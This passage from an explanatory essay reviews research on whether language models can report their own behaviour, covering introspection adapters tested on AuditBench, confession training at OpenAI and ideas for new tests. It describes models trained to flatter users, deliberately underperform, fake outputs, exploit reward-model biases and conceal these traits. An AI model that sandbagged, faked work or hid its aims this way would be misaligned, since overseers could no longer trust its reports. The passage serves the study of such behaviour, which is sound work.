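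Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, used a larger model, Llama 3.3 70B, and hundreds of versions of it fine-tuned to have many kinds of behaviour. They tested their adapter on AuditBench, a set of 56 models that other researchers had given concerning behaviours, including sycophantic deference, and had trained not to confess. With ten guesses for each model, an AI agent investigating them identified the behaviour 59 per cent of the time using the adapter and 53 per cent using the next-best tool.

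The adapter also produced many false confessions, often attributing behaviours from its own training to models that didn't have them. Shenoy and colleagues tried it on two models that deliberately underperform on tests. Behaviour of this kind was reported in 33.0 per cent of replies, compared with 15.8 per cent for similar models that don't underperform deliberately. Someone who put the chance that a model was deliberately underperforming at 10 per cent should raise that estimate only to about 19 per cent after one such reply.

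Even so, the adapters probably relied on information already in the models. On a smaller model, adding a single fixed pattern at one layer more than doubled the rate of correct reports, and an addition that small could hardly have contained descriptions of all the behaviours.

A model trained on correct reports may learn to produce them without using its internal state. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) describes a remedy in which researchers alter the internal signal during training, so that the correct report changes with it. This improved the model's reports, especially on unfamiliar data. The improvement carried over to new positions in the text, but not to neurons or layers left out of the training.

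*Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) reports that a model's ability to describe its decisions accurately lagged far behind its ability to make them, then appeared suddenly later in training. If chatbots learn the same way, an update could make one flatter users well before it could describe the change.

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an early method for training a model to give a more limited kind of self-report, in which it reports when it has broken an instruction or taken a shortcut. In an example reproduced in The Decoder's *OpenAI tests confessions to uncover hidden AI misbehavior*, the model had to count things in its text and faked the counts by adding wrong numbers to its sentences. In its separate confession, it reported that it had not met the counting requirement.

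In OpenAI's stress tests, the model broke a rule and then hid it only 4.4 per cent of the time. As training taught it to trick a weak automatic judge with its main answer, its confessions became more accurate. Encouragingly, this suggests that a reward can corrupt a model's answers without corrupting its reports about them. But a model that confessed after every reply would never hide anything, so the 4.4 per cent means little without the rate of false confessions. Models can confess falsely even without special training, as ChatGPT did when it apologised to Janelle Shane for advice it had never given.

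A confession about sycophancy would also be harder to train than one about counting, because anyone can check a word count but people disagree about when encouragement becomes flattery. If OpenAI used thumbs-up clicks to judge confessions, it could reward the model for confessing whatever users already suspected.

### Habits, triggers and training changes

Someone who asks a chatbot "Why are you flattering me?" may want to know whether it flatters people in general, what in the conversation prompted this reply, or what in its training produced the habit. Answering each question takes a different ability, and researchers have tested some of these abilities much more than others.

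The evidence that models can explain their own behaviour is strongest for describing habits. GPT-4o and related models can describe preferences that fine-tuning has instilled, at least when the question is neutral and specific. To test whether sycophancy impairs this ability, researchers could take the open models whose sycophancy Yang and colleagues measured at different stages of training and ask them to rate how sycophantic they are. If the ratings rose and fell with the measured sycophancy, and stayed the same whether the user sounded suspicious or pleased, they would be some evidence of how sycophantic a model is.

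The trigger of a reply is the phrase, instruction or memory without which the reply would have been different. Researchers can check whether a model has named the trigger correctly by removing the suspected trigger and running the model again. The experiments with hints tested models in this way, and the models often did badly. A model can reread a trigger that is in its context, so it may guess correctly. But a second model that read the same conversation might guess just as well, and researchers would need to make that comparison before crediting the first with special knowledge of itself.

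There is far less evidence that a model can name the training change behind a habit. The closest test used a version of Llama that researchers had trained to exploit the biases of reward models and to conceal that it was doing so. When Shenoy and colleagues asked it 100 general questions, it admitted to 16 of its 52 known behaviours with their adapter and 2 without it. It never said that it was trying to get high scores from a reward model, the aim that connected all 52 behaviours.

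That failure has more than one possible explanation. The model had learned to hide its aim, and the adapter had learned to report only one behaviour per model. An aim also differs somewhat from a training change, since a model could know that it sought high scores without knowing how it came to seek them.

Shenoy and colleagues found a similar gap in nine models trained on coded conversations to comply with harmful requests. The adapter detected the willingness to comply at least once in seven of them, but it never mentioned the code through which they had learned it.

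There is a reason to expect this limit. *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning* (2026) writes the weights of a fine-tuned model as

*θ* = *θ*₀ + *τ*

where *θ*₀ is the original set of weights and *τ* is everything that fine-tuning changed. An adapter learns to answer questions about the behaviour that *τ* produces. For the April update, *τ* would be the whole difference between GG and HH, with no separate record of each change. An adapter built for GG might have warned OpenAI before the launch that HH flattered people more, but probably not which change was responsible.

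Researchers could use AuditBench to test directly whether models can name a training change. AuditBench gave models the same 14 behaviours by two methods, fine-tuning some on example conversations and others on invented documents. Shenoy and colleagues scored only whether the adapter helped to identify the behaviour. Researchers could also ask each model which method had produced its behaviour, and check whether the answers were right more than half the time.
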